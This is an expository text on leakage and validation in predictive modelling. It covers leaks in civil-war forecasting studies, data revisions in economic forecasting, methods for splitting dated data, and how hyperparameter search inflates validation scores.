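Political scientists use data such as a country's income per person and population to predict whether a civil war will break out there. Logistic regression was the standard method for decades. From 2016, several papers reported that random forests and boosting predicted much better.

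Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, searched 124 papers and found 12 that predicted civil war, tested on held-out data and shared all their code and data. They found leaks in four of the 12, all published in leading journals, and these were the only four that claimed an advantage for complex models. The table gives the AUC for the three papers that used that measure, alongside the AUC of the best logistic regression in each.

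| Paper | Complex model, reported | Complex model, corrected | Logistic regression, reported | Logistic regression, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muchlinski and colleagues, 2016 | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| Colaresi and Mahmood, 2017 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Wang, 2019 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

Muchlinski and colleagues used a temporal split, testing their random forest on the years after 2000. But more than 95% of the values in the test set were missing, and 70 of its 90 columns were empty. They filled the gaps with a program that used the training rows and the outcome of every row, including the test rows. Peaceful test rows therefore received values typical of peaceful training rows, and the random forest could predict the outcomes from filled-in values that already depended on them.

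As in the ship data, the leak helped the trees more than the linear model. A forest can pick out the narrow band of values that the program gave to peaceful rows, while logistic regression can only make the predicted risk rise or fall as an input grows.

Kapoor and Narayanan reproduced the effect in a simulation with one input. Its average was 1 higher in war rows than in peace rows, and its standard deviation was 1 in both. With complete data, the best possible rule would be right only about 69% of the time. They deleted values at random and filled them in using the training and test sets together. The more values they deleted, the better the model seemed to do.

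Colaresi and Mahmood reused a table in which Muchlinski and colleagues had already imputed the missing values. They trained on the years before 1988 and tested on the rest. This temporal split was sound, but the leak was already in the data. Wang used the same table with cross-validation. When Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the imputation and also tested on the later years, Wang's best model had an AUC of 0.77, against 0.80 for logistic regression.

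In the fourth paper, Kaufman, Kraft and Sen predicted whether a country was at war in a given year. Their inputs included counts of wars in progress from other datasets and the estimated length of the war, which practically contained the answer. They reported 99.0% accuracy for boosting. Without those columns, its accuracy was 97.4%, slightly below the 97.5% that Kapoor and Narayanan got by predicting the same outcome as the year before. Kaufman, Kraft and Sen had compared their models with always predicting peace, which is right 86.1% of the time.

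The corrected scores do not prove that logistic regression is better. The test set from Muchlinski and colleagues contains only 19 outbreaks of war, and the one from Colaresi and Mahmood contains 29. Another of the 12 papers, with 11 outbreaks, had an AUC of 0.85 with a 95% confidence interval of 0.66 to 0.95. Differences of a few hundredths between the corrected models could easily be due to chance.

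The 0.64 for the first paper is also a weak measure of what a random forest could do with good data. Kapoor and Narayanan had to use a different program to fill in the missing values, and 70 of the columns still had no real values in the test set. They think the corrected scores for the other two papers in the table may still be too high, because they filled in the test rows as a batch, while a forecaster may have to handle them one at a time.

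These errors were impossible to find by reading the papers. Two published critiques of Muchlinski and colleagues' paper missed the imputation error, which remained in the revised code the team released in reply.

### Figures that change after publication

Governments publish the first estimate of a month's industrial production soon after the month ends, then revise it as more information comes in. Economists call the full set of figures available on a given date a vintage. In the data that Heij and colleagues used, the figure for October 1988 appears in 245 monthly vintages. A file downloaded today normally contains only the latest vintage, so a model trained on it has more accurate inputs for past months than any forecaster had at the time.

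The revisions can be large. Annualised growth in US industrial production over the last half of 2007 was first estimated at 0.8% and later revised to 2.2%. For one-month growth, the correlation between the first and final figures is 0.85 for industrial production and only 0.55 for the coincident index. Squaring these correlations shows that the first release accounts for about 72% of the variance of the final figure for industrial production and 30% for the coincident index. Some figures changed again more than ten years after their first publication.

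*Forecasting Output with the Composite Leading Index* (Diebold and Rudebusch, 1991) tested how data revisions affect forecasts. Earlier researchers had judged the leading index either by its fit to the whole sample or by its errors on a later part of the sample, which is a temporal split. Diebold and Rudebusch instead used the versions of the index that forecasters would have had at the time. The revised index considerably improved predictions of industrial production, but this benefit disappeared with the versions available at the time, and a simple autoregressive model was often the best.

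Heij and colleagues repeated the comparison for 1989 to 2009 and got the opposite result. With real-time data, the index reduced the mean squared error of industrial production forecasts by 10% to 15%. A method that built its own summary of the ten component series reduced it by 15% to 20%. All the methods did even better on revised data.

Part of the disagreement may come from a leak that helped the baseline. Diebold and Rudebusch used real-time figures for the index but final figures for past industrial production, which the baseline autoregressive model also used. The index therefore had less to add than it would for a real forecaster. *Real-time macroeconomic forecasting with leading indicators* (2011), the journal version of Heij and colleagues' paper, argues that this mixture hides the index's predictive value. But the two studies cover different decades, so the change of method may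 not fully explain the reversal.

Splitting by date doesn't prevent leakage from revisions, because every row before the split date already contains its revised value. Forecasters can avoid this leak by training on the data vintage that existed at each forecast origin, as Heij and colleagues did. Heij and colleagues still scored the forecasts against the final figures, which is reasonable because forecasters want to predict what actually happened. The revised figures only have to stay out of the inputs and the training outcomes.

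If old vintages of the data exist, an analyst can measure the leak by running the same model on the old and latest vintages. Otherwise, some researchers imitate real-time forecasting by cutting off the latest vintage at successive dates. *Macroeconomic nowcasting (st)ability*, a study of estimating current economic conditions before official figures appear, finds that this does not replace a real-time test. Both the choice of model and its forecasts can change with the vintage.

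The same two problems affect time-series foundation models, which developers pretrain on large collections of series. *MACROCAST* (2026) distinguishes the risk that a model's training data include the values it has to forecast from the bias caused by training on revised figures. Ending the training data before the test period removes the first problem but not the second, because the earlier figures are still the revised ones.

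## How to split data by time

A clinic wants to predict, at the end of each day, how many of its patients will need emergency care over the next 30 days. The inputs describe the 28 days up to and including that day. The clinic has records for days 1 to 1,000 and makes one row per day. This gives 943 complete rows, from day 28, the first with 28 days of inputs, to day 970, the last with 30 days of records after it.

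### One holdout at the end

A single holdout splits the data by time once, at one forecast origin. If the origin is the end of day 800, the test set is rows 801 to 970.

The training set has to stop 30 days before the origin, day 800. Row 770 counts emergencies on days 771 to 800, so the clinic knew its outcome at the origin. Row 771 counts days 772 to 801, so its total was not yet known. The analyst therefore drops rows 771 to 800 and trains on rows 28 to 770.

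A forward test does not need an extra gap for the 28-day look-back. The inputs of row 801 cover days 774 to 801, and some training outcomes cover the same days, but the clinic would have had all those figures when it made the forecast. Dropping more than 30 rows would test a more outdated model than the clinic would use. A longer gap makes sense only if real use involves a delay, such as the clinic receiving its data two weeks late.

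A single holdout needs only one fit and imitates real use directly, but it assumes that the months after the origin are typical of the months in which the clinic will use the model. Although the test set has 170 rows, their 30-day outcomes overlap heavily and together cover 199 days, enough for only six separate 30-day counts.

### Rolling the origin forward

Rolling-origin evaluation repeats the holdout at several dates. For example, the analyst starts with the origin at day 500, trains on rows up to 470 and tests on rows 501 to 600. The origin then moves to day 600, and the analyst refits the model on rows up to 570 and tests it on rows 601 to 700. After repeating this at days 700, 800 and 900, with the same 30-row gap each time, the analyst has fitted five models and tested them on a total of 470 rows.

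With a growing window, each model trains on all the data up to its origin, which assumes that old data remain useful. The first model has only 443 training rows and the last has 843, so the early scores tend to be worse than a model trained on the full record would get.

With a sliding window, every model trains on the same number of recent rows, here perhaps the latest 443. This suits data that drift, because the model can adapt by "discarding older and less relevant observations" (Swanson and White, 1997). The drawback is a smaller training set at the later origins. The test should use the same window the clinic will use when it refits the model.

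*A comparison of machine learning model validation schemes for non-stationary time series* (Schnaubelt, 2019) describes a variant that tests each model on all later rows instead of only the next block. The most recent rows then count several times in the evaluation, which helps if they best represent the future. But models trained only on very early data must also predict the end of the record, which may be much further ahead than anyone needs to forecast.

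### Holding out blocks from the middle

Forward tests never use the first part of the record for testing, and they train on less data than cross-validation does. Blocked cross-validation avoids both problems by cutting the record into, say, five continuous blocks and using them as the folds of an ordinary cross-validation. Neighbouring moments are then split between training and test sets only at the edges of each block.

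The drawback of blocked cross-validation is that most models train on rows from after the test block, which no forecaster could have had. The method therefore assumes that the relation between inputs and outcome is the same before and after each block. A block can also remove conditions that the model needs to learn. If the clinic's record contained only one winter and a block covered it, the model would have to predict winter emergencies without having seen any. In a review of ecological work, Roberts (2017) warns that blocking can overstate error by forcing models to extrapolate in this way. The review still finds blocking nearly always better than random cross-validation when the aim is to predict beyond the training data.

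At the edges, the analyst can drop rows on both sides of the test block. There are several versions of this:

- **h-block cross-validation**, which Burman, Chow and Nolan proposed in 1994, holds out a single row, drops the *h* rows on either side of it, trains on the rest and repeats this for every row. For the clinic that means 943 fits. Racine showed in 2000 that the method need not settle on the right model however long the series gets.
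- **hv-block cross-validation**, Racine's alternative, holds out a row together with the *v* rows on either side, drops *h* more rows beyond each end, and moves the block forward one row at a time. It needs nearly as many fits.
- **Blocked k-fold with gaps** applies the same idea to a few separate blocks. Bergmeir and Benítez, in *On the use of cross-validation for time series predictor evaluation*, used this cheaper version.

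All of them assume that rows more than *h* steps apart are practically independent.

Suppose the clinic's test block is rows 401 to 600. The rule from the forward test still applies before the block, so the analyst drops rows 371 to 400. The gap after the block has to be longer. The target for row 600 is the number of emergencies on days 601 to 630, and a training row avoids those days only if its 28 days of inputs start on day 631 or later. The first such row is 658, so the analyst drops rows 601 to 657. Together the two gaps remove 87 of the 743 rows outside the test block, or about 12%.

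Purged cross-validation, which Marcos López de Prado developed in 2017 for financial data, removes nearly the same rows in two steps. Purging removes every training row whose outcome period overlaps that of a test row, which after the clinic's block means rows 601 to 629. An embargo then removes the next 28 rows, 630 to 657, to deal with inputs calculated from data in the test period. Because purging checks each outcome's dates individually, it also works when outcomes take different lengths of time, such as trades that end when a price reaches some level. The analyst needs a start and end date for every outcome and must choose the length of the embargo.

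A gap of this length keeps training and test rows from being built from the same days, but it does not remove dependence in the series itself. If correlation shrinks by the same factor with each extra day of separation, two days 57 apart have a correlation of 0.002 when neighbouring days have a correlation of 0.9, and 0.56 when neighbouring days have a correlation of 0.99.

Random folds with gaps discard much more training data. The procedure, known as modified or non-dependent cross-validation, shuffles the rows and then deletes every training row that is too close to a test row. With ten folds and a gap of five rows, a training row is kept only if none of the five rows on either side of it is in the test fold, which leaves about 35% of the training rows (0.9 to the tenth power). The clinic needs a gap of 29 rows to keep outcomes from overlapping, which leaves about 0.2%, or two rows out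 of roughly 850.

### When ordinary cross-validation is enough

Splitting by time is not always necessary. Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018) show in *A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series* that standard k-fold cross-validation, with shuffled rows, is valid for a purely autoregressive model (one whose only inputs are past values of the series) if its errors are uncorrelated.

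The reason is easiest to see by writing each outcome as $y_i = \mu_i + \varepsilon_i$, where $\mu_i$ is the best possible prediction from the inputs and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise with variance $\sigma^2$. Let $m_i$ be the prediction for row $i$ from a model fitted without that row. Its expected squared error is

$$E[(y_i - m_i)^2] = \sigma^2 + E[(\mu_i - m_i)^2] - 2E[m_i\varepsilon_i].$$

The first term is noise that no model can remove. The second is the model's distance from the best prediction, which the analyst wants to measure. The third is a covariance like the one that creates optimism in training error. If this covariance is zero, cross-validation ranks models correctly on average.

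The third term is zero for independent rows, because the other rows contain no information about $\varepsilon_i$. It is large for a model whose only input is the date, because the model copies a neighbouring day whose noise is nearly the same. An autoregressive model with enough past values already accounts for that similarity through its inputs. Only a new shock remains in each row, and the shocks in neighbouring rows do not help to predict it, so training on those rows does almost no harm.

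The model does not have to be exactly right. For example, it is enough for the model to contain a more appropriate one as a special case, as a model with ten past values does when the series depends on only three of them. Bergmeir and colleagues point out that machine learning models often do, and that cross-validation can then detect when they overfit.

Lusompa (2025), in *A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation*, shows that the third term is not exactly zero even under these conditions. Suppose each value in a series is a fraction of the previous one plus a shock. If row $i$ is left out, row $i+1$ is still in the training set, and its input is $y_i$, which contains the shock $\varepsilon_i$. The estimated coefficient, and so the prediction for row $i$, depends slightly on noise the model should not have seen. The last row is an exception, since every other row comes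 before it. The bias disappears as the series gets longer and the estimated coefficient converges. According to Lusompa, Bergmeir and colleagues took the third term to be approximately zero, and their proof is about how correlated errors affect the second term.

Lusompa does not estimate the size of the bias, but for a simple model and a long series there is little reason to expect it to matter much. The other conditions matter more in practice:

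- An input such as the date, or one calculated from later values, takes the model outside the proof.
- A model with too few past values leaves serial dependence in its errors. Analysts can test for this. *CVar*, a function by Caceres and Hyndman for the statistical language R, cross-validates autoregressive models and includes a Ljung-Box test, which checks whether errors at different lags are still correlated.
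- The series must be stationary.
- Outcomes must not overlap, as the clinic's 30-day counts do.

### Comparisons on simulated and real series

Earlier simulations favoured cross-validation, but they used stationary series and compared it with a single holdout. Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič (2019), in *Evaluating time series forecasting models*, compared 11 methods on a wider range of data. They hid the last part of each series (30% for the real series) and used each method to estimate a model's error from the earlier part. They then refitted the model on the whole earlier part, measured its actual error on the hidden part, and judged each method by how close its estimate came to that error.

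The first data were 1,000 simulated series of 200 values from each of three stationary processes. Cross-validation generally beat the single holdout on all three, as in the earlier work by Bergmeir and colleagues. Rolling-origin methods, which that work had not included, gave the best estimates for a process in which each value depends on the previous three, and the worst for a moving-average process, in which each value combines the latest two random shocks. The methods differed little on the third process, which was seasonal.

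The second dataset contained 62 real series, including water use in Porto, air quality in an Italian city, river flows and share prices. The best method on average was repeated holdout, which picks ten random origins, trains on the 60% of the series just before each origin and tests on the 10% just after it. A single holdout was nearly as good. Cross-validation tended to underestimate the true error, while the methods that kept time order tended to overestimate it.

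A statistical test classed half of the 62 real series as stationary. On those 31, ordinary shuffled cross-validation gave the best estimates, followed by the repeated holdout. On the other 31, cross-validation was among the worst methods, and the two holdouts were the best. This agrees with the proof by Bergmeir and colleagues, but an analyst has to know whether a series is stationary before relying on cross-validation.

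These are average ranks with large standard deviations, so no method was reliably best on individual series. The 62 series are also not all independent, since 23 of them come from two sources, a set of ten aerospace shares and the Italian air-quality data.

Schnaubelt used simulations to test how much drift it takes to change the ranking. Each setting had 1,000 simulated series of 10,000 values, and the last 20% of each series served as the true future. The table shows the mean squared difference between the estimated and actual error of a linear regression, multiplied by 100. Lower values are better. Each error is the share of variance left unexplained.

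| Simulated series | Shuffled cross-validation | Blocked cross-validation | Growing window | Last 10% only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 0.031 | 0.032 | 0.035 | 0.087 |
| Average level wanders | 2.30 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Dependence on past values fades by 10% | 0.190 | 0.167 | 0.094 | 0.119 |
| Dependence rises and falls in a cycle | 0.277 | 0.265 | 0.301 | 0.487 |
| Dependence wanders randomly | 2.61 | 2.24 | 1.58 | 0.94 |

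Shuffled cross-validation did worse than the forward tests under even slight drift, unless the drift was cyclical and old conditions returned. When Schnaubelt varied how fast the dependence faded, methods with several splits performed about equally well up to a fade of around 6% over the series. Forward tests with several origins did best between 6% and 18%, and validating on the most recent block alone did best beyond that.

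An approximation explains the pattern. Suppose each value is a fraction $\phi$ of the previous one plus a shock, and the fraction drifts. If a model trains on $n$ rows around a time when the fraction is $\phi_t$, and the test comes when it is $\phi_v$, then apart from a small term for the curvature of the drift

$$R^2 \approx \phi_v^2 - (\phi_v - \phi_t)^2 - \frac{1-\phi_t^2}{n}.$$

The first term is the best possible score. The second is the amount by which drift worsens it, and the third is the amount by which having too little data does. If the fraction falls from 0.6 to 0.5 between training and testing, drift worsens the score by 0.01, and the shortage of data worsens it by more than that only with fewer than 64 training rows. Cross-validation keeps $n$ large, which helps with short series. But it tests models on periods close to, or surrounded by, their training data, so it misses part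 of the drift that will affect the final model.

This also explains why the studies disagree about whether the length of the series matters. With a 10% fade, Schnaubelt found that cross-validation worked best below about 2,000 values and forward tests worked best above that. Cerqueira and colleagues varied the length from 100 to 3,000 values and saw no noticeable effect, but their series were stationary, so there was no drift to weigh against the benefit of extra data.

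Schnaubelt found the same ranking on real share prices. The task was to predict which of 250 companies in the S&P 500 share index would do better than the median company on a given day. For a random forest, shuffled cross-validation underestimated the error rate by 0.89 percentage points on average, compared with 0.17 for a forward test with several origins. Models for this task are typically right about 54% of the time, four points better than guessing, so a bias of 0.89 points is a sizeable part of the apparent skill.

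A splitting method can give biased estimates of models' errors and still rank the models correctly. Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares (2021), in *Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting*, used ten splitting methods to choose among 50 models on 3,111 series. The methods found the best model only 7% to 10% of the time, compared with 2% for a random choice. But when they chose a different model, its error was on average only 0.28% to 0.58% higher than the best model's, though the gap was larger on short series. When many models perform almost equally well, the splitting method matters more for the error an analyst reports than for the model they choose.

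### Later dates, new units, or both

Many dated tables contain repeated records of the same units, such as patients, machines or loans. Hendel (2026), in *Auditing Identity and Timing Signals in Operational Logs*, put the earliest 80% of records in training and found that 95% of hard drives and 75% of mortgages had records on both sides of the cut. A temporal split holds out the later records of these units, but the model still trains on their earlier ones.

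The overlap matters because models can recognise units. Hendel trained a classifier to tell whether two hard-drive records 30 to 90 days apart came from the same drive, and its AUC was 1.000 to three decimal places. The AUC was still 0.993 when the non-matching record came from one of the five drives most similar to the original.

Hendel measured the effect on predictions by fitting pairs of models and testing them on the same later rows. Both training sets had the same numbers of positive and negative rows, but only one included earlier rows from the units in the test set. Sharing units raised the AUC by 0.041 for drive failures and 0.043 for mortgages. Leaving out a tenth of the record on either side of the 80% cut reduced the gains to 0.019 and 0.032, and the range for drives then included zero.

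Part of this gain probably comes from leaked outcomes. Hendel labelled every record of a drive that ever failed as positive. A failed drive with records on both sides of the cut almost certainly failed after the cut, so its training rows had a label that nobody could have known at the time. The model could then predict the drive's test labels just by identifying the drive.

A second experiment supports this reading. Hendel predicted whether intensive-care patients would develop sepsis within 12 hours, after filling in missing measurements by carrying the last value forward. The AUC was 0.147 higher when the training set included randomly chosen hours from the test patients than when it contained only other patients. When the training set instead included only the test patients' earlier hours whose 12-hour outcome was already known, and the negative hours had complete follow-up, the difference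 was −0.007. This second comparison is limited because all the available earlier hours were negative, but it suggests that recognising a known patient does not inflate the score if the training outcomes were available by the time of prediction.

Even a fair test on known patients doesn't measure how well a model predicts for new ones. *MOVEBENCH*, a benchmark by Kay, Bar and colleagues (2026), tests models of animal movement on both later locations of the animals in training and animals the models have never seen. It uses GPS locations for more than 800 animals from 110 species. A neural network called deepSSF was the best model overall on the later locations, but on new animals it did worse than a correlated random walk, a simple baseline that draws each step from typical step lengths and turning angles. Most of the other methods also beat this baseline on known animals but not consistently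 on new ones. A temporal split alone would have ranked the wrong model first for predicting the movements of an animal without a tracking history.

The split should therefore copy the situation in which someone will use the model.

| Intended use | Training rows | Test rows |
|---|---|---|
| Known units, later dates (next month's failures among drives already in service) | All units, up to the origin, with known outcomes | The same units after the origin |
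| New units, same period (patients at the same hospital whose records nobody has labelled) | All rows of some units | All rows of other units |
| New units, later dates (next year's loan applicants) | Some units, up to the origin, with known outcomes | Other units after the origin |

If the analyst holds out a fifth of the units and the last fifth of the dates, the third split uses about 64% of the rows for training and 4% for testing, and leaves the other 32% unused. Repeating the split at the same origin with a different fifth of the units each time tests every later row once. This takes five fits, and each model still trains on only 64% of the rows.

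The test should also reach as far past the training data as the model will in use. In another of Hendel's tests, a classifier had to identify which of two records from one drive came first. Its AUC was 0.525 for records a month apart, barely better than guessing, but 0.734 for records three to six months apart. A model meant to be used for six months without refitting needs a test that reaches six months past its training data.

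### Why one test period is not enough

An estimate from a single holdout can be unbiased and still be inaccurate. In Schnaubelt's stationary simulations, the estimate from the last 10% of the data had a mean squared gap about two and a half times as large as the growing window's, and almost all of it came from chance variation between test periods. On real data, the estimate also depends on conditions in the test period. For example, Gurov's forward tests on code deletion gave a concordance from 0.55 to 0.72 depending on the origin, so an analyst with only one origin could have found the model either nearly useless or fairly good.

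With several origins, the analyst can report the score at each one and the range, as well as the average. If the clinic's five origins had errors of 10, 11, 10, 12 and 22, the average of 13 would be higher than the first four errors and well below the last. The reader would want to know what happened in the last period and whether the simple baseline also did badly then. If the error rises steadily from one origin to the next, the average probably understates the error to expect in the coming period.

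One unusual test period can also dominate the average error used to compare models. Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares tried ranking the models within each period and averaging the ranks, which limits the influence of one very large error. This worked about as well as averaging the errors, so there is no strong reason to prefer either.

Five scores from different forecast origins contain less information than five independent experiments, because models with growing windows share most of their training data and neighbouring test periods may share the same conditions. Estimating the standard error by dividing the scores' standard deviation by the square root of five would therefore make their average look more certain than it is.

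Combinatorial purged cross-validation produces more scores from the same record. The analyst cuts the series into, say, six blocks and holds out every possible pair, training on the other four blocks after purging and an embargo. Each block is held out in five of the 15 splits, so the analyst can join the test results into five complete histories and see how much they differ. The method requires 15 fits instead of six and, like blocked cross-validation, trains on data from after the test periods. Because the five histories cover the same days, they show how much the score depends on the choice of training data, but not how the model would do in conditions missing from the record. The clinic's 1,000 days, for example, include at most three winters.

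## How hyperparameter search overfits the validation set

The splits described so far give a fair score to a single model chosen in advance. But most analysts try many combinations of settings, score them all on the same validation rows and keep the best. The selected model's validation score then overstates its performance even without a leak, and a long search can make the overstatement large.

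### The best of many noisy scores

A hyperparameter setting's validation score is its true skill plus noise that depends on which cases are in the validation set. A setting can score highest because it is good or because those cases happen to suit it.

Suppose an analyst tries $K$ settings of equal skill, and the noise $\varepsilon_k$ in each score follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. Let $M$ be the largest of the $K$ noise values, which is the amount by which the winner's score is too high. For any positive number $t$,

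$$e^{tE[M]} \le E[e^{tM}] \le \sum_{k=1}^{K} E[e^{t\varepsilon_k}] = K e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}.$$

The first inequality holds because the exponential curve bends upwards, and the second because the largest of several positive numbers is never more than their sum. Taking logarithms and dividing by $t$ gives $E[M] \le \ln K/t + t\sigma^2/2$. The right-hand side is smallest when $t = \sqrt{2\ln K}/\sigma$, so

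$$E[M] \le \sigma\sqrt{2\ln K}.$$

If the noise is independent across settings, the expected maximum slowly approaches this limit as $K$ grows. For 100 settings, the limit is 3.03σ and the expected maximum is 2.51σ.

Suppose 100 independent hyperparameter settings have no skill, and each guesses the answers to 1,000 yes-or-no cases. Each setting's accuracy has a standard deviation of √(0.25/1,000), or 1.58 percentage points. The best of the 100 is expected to score about 2.51 standard deviations above the 50% average, which is 50 + 2.51 × 1.58, or about 54%. Someone who saw only the best setting and compared it with 50% would calculate that a guesser had less than a 1% chance of doing so well.

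Serial dependence makes this much worse. If both the outcomes and the predictions tend to stay the same for 20 rows, a guesser is right or wrong on 20 rows at a time, so the 1,000 rows are equivalent to only 50 independent ones. The standard deviation of its accuracy rises to 7.07 percentage points, and the expected best accuracy rises to about 68%.

| Settings tried, none with any skill | Expected best accuracy, 1,000 independent cases | Same, 1,000 cases worth 50 |
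|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 10 | 52.4% | 60.9% |
| 100 | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| 1,000 | 55.1% | 72.9% |

The number of settings matters less than the noise in each score. When the cases are independent, trying 1,000 settings instead of 10 adds 2.7 points to the best accuracy. Having fewer independent cases adds 8.5 points even with only 10 settings.

Similar settings also inflate the score less. If the noise in any two scores has a correlation of 0.9, as it might for neighbouring penalty strengths, the inflation shrinks to √(1 − 0.9), or about 0.32, of what it would be with independent noise. The best of 100 guessers then scores about 51.3% on the 1,000 independent cases.

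Roth's data fit this theory closely. A random forest's results vary slightly with the random seed, although no seed is really better than another. Across 1,965 datasets, Roth measured how far the best AUC from several seeds exceeded the average. The excess was 0.012 for 5 seeds, 0.016 for 10, 0.021 for 25, 0.024 for 50 and 0.026 for 100. For noise with a standard deviation of 0.0104, the expected maximum of independent draws is 0.012, 0.016, 0.020, 0.023 and 0.026. Logistic regression gives the same result with every seed, so its excess was zero.

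### Better models with inflated scores

Real settings do differ in skill, so a search also finds better models. If true skill varies between settings with standard deviation $\tau$, and both skill and noise follow bell curves, the expected share of the winner's lead over the average setting that is real is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}.$$

Suppose the standard deviation is 1 point for the settings' true accuracies and 1.58 points for the noise, as it was with 1,000 independent cases. The best validation score among 100 settings will then be about 4.7 points above the average. About 1.3 of those points are real, and the other 3.4 will vanish on new data. The search was worth doing, but the validation score overstates the gain.

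Roth tested a pool of 19 settings for logistic regression, decision trees and random forests. The flawed workflow drew some at random, scored them on the test set and reported the best. The correct workflow used a single random setting. When the flawed workflow drew 10 settings, its AUC was on average 0.040 higher than the correct workflow's, and it was higher on 92% of the 2,047 datasets.

Part of this gap is real skill, because the best of 10 settings is usually better than one picked at random. More data help separate skill from noise, since the noise shrinks while real differences between the settings remain.

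| Rows | Excess AUC, best of 10 settings | Excess AUC, best of 10 seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.115 | 0.137 |
| 500 | 0.049 | 0.060 |
| 2,000 | 0.053 | 0.059 |
| 5,000 | 0.036 | 0.007 |
| 10,000 | 0.039 | 0.005 |

At 10,000 rows the gap for seeds has almost disappeared, so most of the 0.039 gap for settings is probably real. Roth estimates that noise makes up about 90% of the selection effect at typical dataset sizes, but that is hard to reconcile with a gap for settings that is nearly as large at 10,000 rows.

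The exact share cannot be calculated from these data. The figures up to 2,000 rows come from 239 datasets, and the others come from 152 larger ones. Noise should fall by a factor of about 1.6 between 2,000 and 5,000 rows, but the seed excess falls by a factor of eight, so the change of datasets must explain some of the drop. The two workflows should also have tied when there was only one setting to choose from, but the flawed one scored 0.021 lower. Roth attributes this to noise, but noise would average out over 2,047 datasets. The two workflows probably differed in some other way, which leaves the 0.040 uncertain by a similar amount.

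### Nested validation

The remedy is to evaluate the selected model on data that the search never used. Stone described an early version of this in 1974, using a second level of left-out data. Varma and Simon showed in 2006 that when cross-validation also chooses the model, an unbiased estimate of its performance needs this second level. Cawley and Talbot analysed in 2010 how a search can overfit the validation criterion.

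Wainer and Cawley give the procedure as a short program in *Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications* (2018). With five folds at each level, it works like this:

1. Divide the rows into five outer folds and set one aside.
2. Divide the remaining rows into five inner folds.
3. Fit each candidate setting on four inner folds, score it on the fifth, and repeat until every inner fold has served for scoring. Average the five scores.
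4. Refit the setting with the best average on all the rows outside the outer fold.
5. Score that model on the outer fold.
6. Repeat steps 1 to 5 for the other four outer folds and average the five outer scores.

The result is an estimate for the whole procedure, including the search. It does not apply to any particular setting, since the search may choose a different one in each outer fold. To get the final model, the analyst runs the inner search once more on all the rows.

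Nested cross-validation takes more computing time. Barnard (2026) notes in *RobustModelMaker* that the inner searches need one fit for every combination of outer fold, inner fold and setting. With five folds at both levels and 100 settings, that is 2,500 fits instead of 500. Barnard also cites work by Vabalas and colleagues on small samples, where ordinary cross-validation inflated accuracy more as the search grew. Nesting removed the inflation but gave noisier estimates.

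For dated rows, each inner validation period has to come after its inner training period, and the test period has to come last. The clinic from the previous section, which predicts emergencies over the next 30 days, could proceed as follows:

1. Set aside rows 801 to 970 as the test period.
2. Choose two inner forecast origins, at days 600 and 700. For the origin at day 600, train every setting on rows 28 to 570 and validate it on rows 601 to 700. For the one at day 700, train on rows 28 to 670 and validate on rows 701 to 770.
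3. Average each setting's error over the two validation periods and choose the lowest.
4. Refit the chosen setting on rows 28 to 770.
5. Score it once on the test period.

The validation rows stop at 770, the last row whose outcome is known by day 800. If the clinic tests at several outer origins, it has to rerun the search at each one using only the data available then. An easy mistake is to search once over the whole record and then roll the origin forward with the winning setting. Every fit then uses only past rows, but the search that chose the setting has already used data from all the test periods.

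The clinic also has to avoid changing a setting after it has seen the test score. *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Forecast Index-Futures Returns?* (2026) describes one way to prevent this. The researchers made all their development choices on data from 2023 and 2024, and locked their main hypotheses and code early on 4 November 2026. They opened the blind test set once, about five hours later, and a further hold-out set that evening.

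*Quant-Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that do trading research, limits the search by allowing participants at most five evaluations on the research period, 2022 to 2023, and keeps 2024 sealed for the final score. The best of five strategies with no skill is expected to score 1.16 standard deviations above average, compared with 2.51 for the best of 100. The cap doesn't cover every trial, because participants can also split the research period into their own training and validation sets.

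### When more search makes the model worse

An inflated score does not harm the model if the search still picks a good setting, but sometimes the search picks a worse setting than one it had already found. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) call this overtuning and define it exactly in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*.

A hyperparameter search keeps a current best setting, the one with the lowest validation error so far. When a new setting replaces it, validation error falls or stays the same, but error on new data may rise. Overtuning is the current best setting's error on new data minus the lowest such error among all the settings that have held that position. Relative overtuning divides this difference by the largest reduction in error on new data that any of those settings achieved compared with the first.

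For example, suppose the first setting has an error of 0.20 on new data, a later one reaches 0.15, and the search ends with one at 0.17. Overtuning is 0.02, and relative overtuning is 0.02/0.05, or 0.4, so the search lost 40% of its improvement. A relative overtuning of 1 means the final setting is no better than the first, and a value above 1 means it is worse.

Schneider and colleagues calculated this for the published records of seven large tuning studies, all with scores on a separate test set. About 60% of the runs had no overtuning, 70% had a relative value below 0.1, and about 10% had a value above 1. One study had almost no overtuning, while in two others more than half of the runs had some and more than 15% had a value above 1.

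These percentages exclude the 38.5% of runs in which the search never improved the test error by more than 0.001, because the relative measure would divide by almost zero. Some of the excluded searches may have only increased the test error. However, the measure compares the final setting's test error with the lowest of several noisy test errors. That lowest error is partly due to luck, so some of the measured overtuning is the best-of-K effect in the test set.

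To find out what makes overtuning more likely, Schneider and colleagues analysed 14,400 random searches of 500 settings each. Their statistical model gives the following changes in the odds that a search has any overtuning:

| Change in the search | Odds of overtuning |
|---|---|
| 5,000 rows instead of 500 | 47% lower |
| Five repeats of five-fold cross-validation instead of one holdout | 38% lower |
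| CatBoost, a form of boosting, instead of a penalised linear model | 5 times as high |

Longer searches raised the odds of overfitting at first, but the effect then levelled off. The pattern fits the theory, since more rows and more splits reduce the noise in each score, and flexible models give the search more ways to fit that noise. A search on time-stamped rows with strong serial dependence should behave like one on a much smaller dataset, but the study did not test this.

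Holding out another set of rows for the final choice between settings does not always help. Schneider and colleagues cite an experiment by Lévesque in which it made the chosen models worse, because it left less data for the search.

### When the bias does little harm

Nested validation takes a lot of computation, and an analyst who only wants to choose a good model may not need it. Wainer and Cawley compared it with flat cross-validation, which uses the same folds to choose the hyperparameters and to compare the tuned algorithms. They split each of 115 real datasets with yes-or-no outcomes in half six times. Each time, they used one half to choose an algorithm with each method and the other half to measure how good each choice was.

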